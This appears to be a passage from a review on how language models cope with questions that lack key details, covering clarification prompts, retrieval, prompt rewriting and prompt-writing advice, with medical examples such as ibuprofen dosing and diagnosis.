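| Conversations without any of these faults or an irrelevant question | 31.8% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

Telling the model to ask for clarification cut wrong assumptions by about two-thirds, but conversations became more than twice as long and accuracy fell slightly. The tuned instruction gave more detail about when to ask and how precise to be. The researchers developed it from conversations on the same test sets, so it might help less elsewhere.

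The plain instruction to clarify worked better when users asked for charts from a table of data. The share of faultless conversations rose from 19.9% to 29.6%, perhaps because those requests left more choices open and gave the model more relevant things to ask about.

Wrong assumptions also did little harm in the test, because the simulated user always noticed and corrected them. Someone who asks about ibuprofen may take the suggested dose without noticing the mistake. One wrong assumption can then do more harm than several annoying questions, so the best balance between asking and answering for trivia probably involves too few questions for medicine.

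Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, combine these concerns in one score. A conversation earns 1 point if the model identifies what the user meant, and loses points for the length of the model's messages and for faults such as useless questions. They found that models with similar accuracy could differ considerably in efficiency and in when they stopped asking questions. A score like this depends on the chosen penalties, and a medical version would need a much larger penalty for a confident wrong answer than for an extra question.

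### What retrieval and larger models cannot supply

Retrieval means searching documents and adding the relevant passages to the prompt. For the ibuprofen question, it can find the current dosing rules and a list of drugs that interact with ibuprofen. A larger model may have learned many of these facts in training. But neither a leaflet nor training on public text would show whether this user takes an anticoagulant.

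In the diagnosis task, the models put the right broad category among their top five answers at least 93% of the time, even with half of the symptoms missing. Their general medical knowledge was enough to find the category, but they needed the missing symptoms to choose a disease within it.

General knowledge helps a model decide what to ask. A model that has read that ibuprofen interacts with anticoagulants can ask about anticoagulants or list them as a separate case. Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that giving models the full clinical guidelines substantially improved their accuracy, although they still made mistakes. But *Knowing but Not Showing* reported that retrieved documents can also make a model less likely to ask. This may be because a page of relevant text makes the prompt look complete.

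As with the vet's records, an assistant that can search the patient's medication list may find the anticoagulant there. The list may be out of date, though, so the assistant should still confirm a risky drug with the patient.

Rewriting the prompt has the same limit. In the diagnosis task, rephrasing improved exact accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points on average. Naik, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Agent-Based Detection and Resolution of Incompleteness and Ambiguity*. Their system labelled questions as incomplete, ambiguous or normal and rewrote the faulty ones before GPT-3.5 answered. On patient-doctor conversations, accuracy by the third turn rose from 26% to between 50% and 66%, depending on the rewriting model. The conversation could have supplied more context by then, and accuracy on the first turn was still at most 15%.

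The same system lowered first-turn accuracy from 92% to between 71% and 75% on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. Naik and colleagues attribute the drop to the labelling step, which should have let these questions through unchanged. GPT-3.5 is obsolete, so the drop may be smaller with current models.

### What better prompts achieve

Users can also supply the facts themselves. Maaz and colleagues advise people who write teaching cases to be clear, give context, state the goal, specify the output format, and apply safeguards such as checking the result. They warn that an imprecise prompt such as "make a diabetes case" might lead a model to add liver or kidney disease that distracts learners, or to claim that diet alone controlled the patient's diabetes in two weeks.

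These two faults need different fixes. The extra illness is a default detail, and the teacher can prevent it by writing that the patient has no other conditions. Kidney disease is a common complication of diabetes, though, so whether it is a distraction depends on the lesson. The two-week recovery misrepresents the disease. More facts about the patient might not prevent that, so someone with medical knowledge still has to check the case.

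Maaz and colleagues also expand "Create a pediatric case" into a much longer prompt. They specify a check-up for a five-year-old at a free clinic in Philadelphia, explain that nurse practitioner students will use the case to practise assessing vaccinations and development, and ask for the child's height and weight. The model no longer has to choose the age, setting or purpose, but it still has to make up the height and weight. That's fine for a fictional child, but if the child were real and the chart lacked those measurements, the same request would encourage the model to invent them.

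The examples illustrate the advice but don't test it, and Maaz and colleagues call for studies that do. Results for general instructions are mixed. Omar and colleagues found that a cautionary prompt made models elaborate on false details less often, but they still did it frequently. The longer prompt from Maaz and colleagues ends by inviting the model to ask clarifying questions before it responds, which could prompt the teacher to add forgotten facts. But Abbasian and colleagues note that on MediQ, the set of medical cases with missing patient information, prompting models to ask questions did not consistently improve their performance.

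Advice on writing prompts suits teachers better than patients. A teacher who wants a diabetes case knows which details matter and can choose them freely. Someone who asks about ibuprofen may not know that anticoagulants matter, and so may have no reason to mention taking one.
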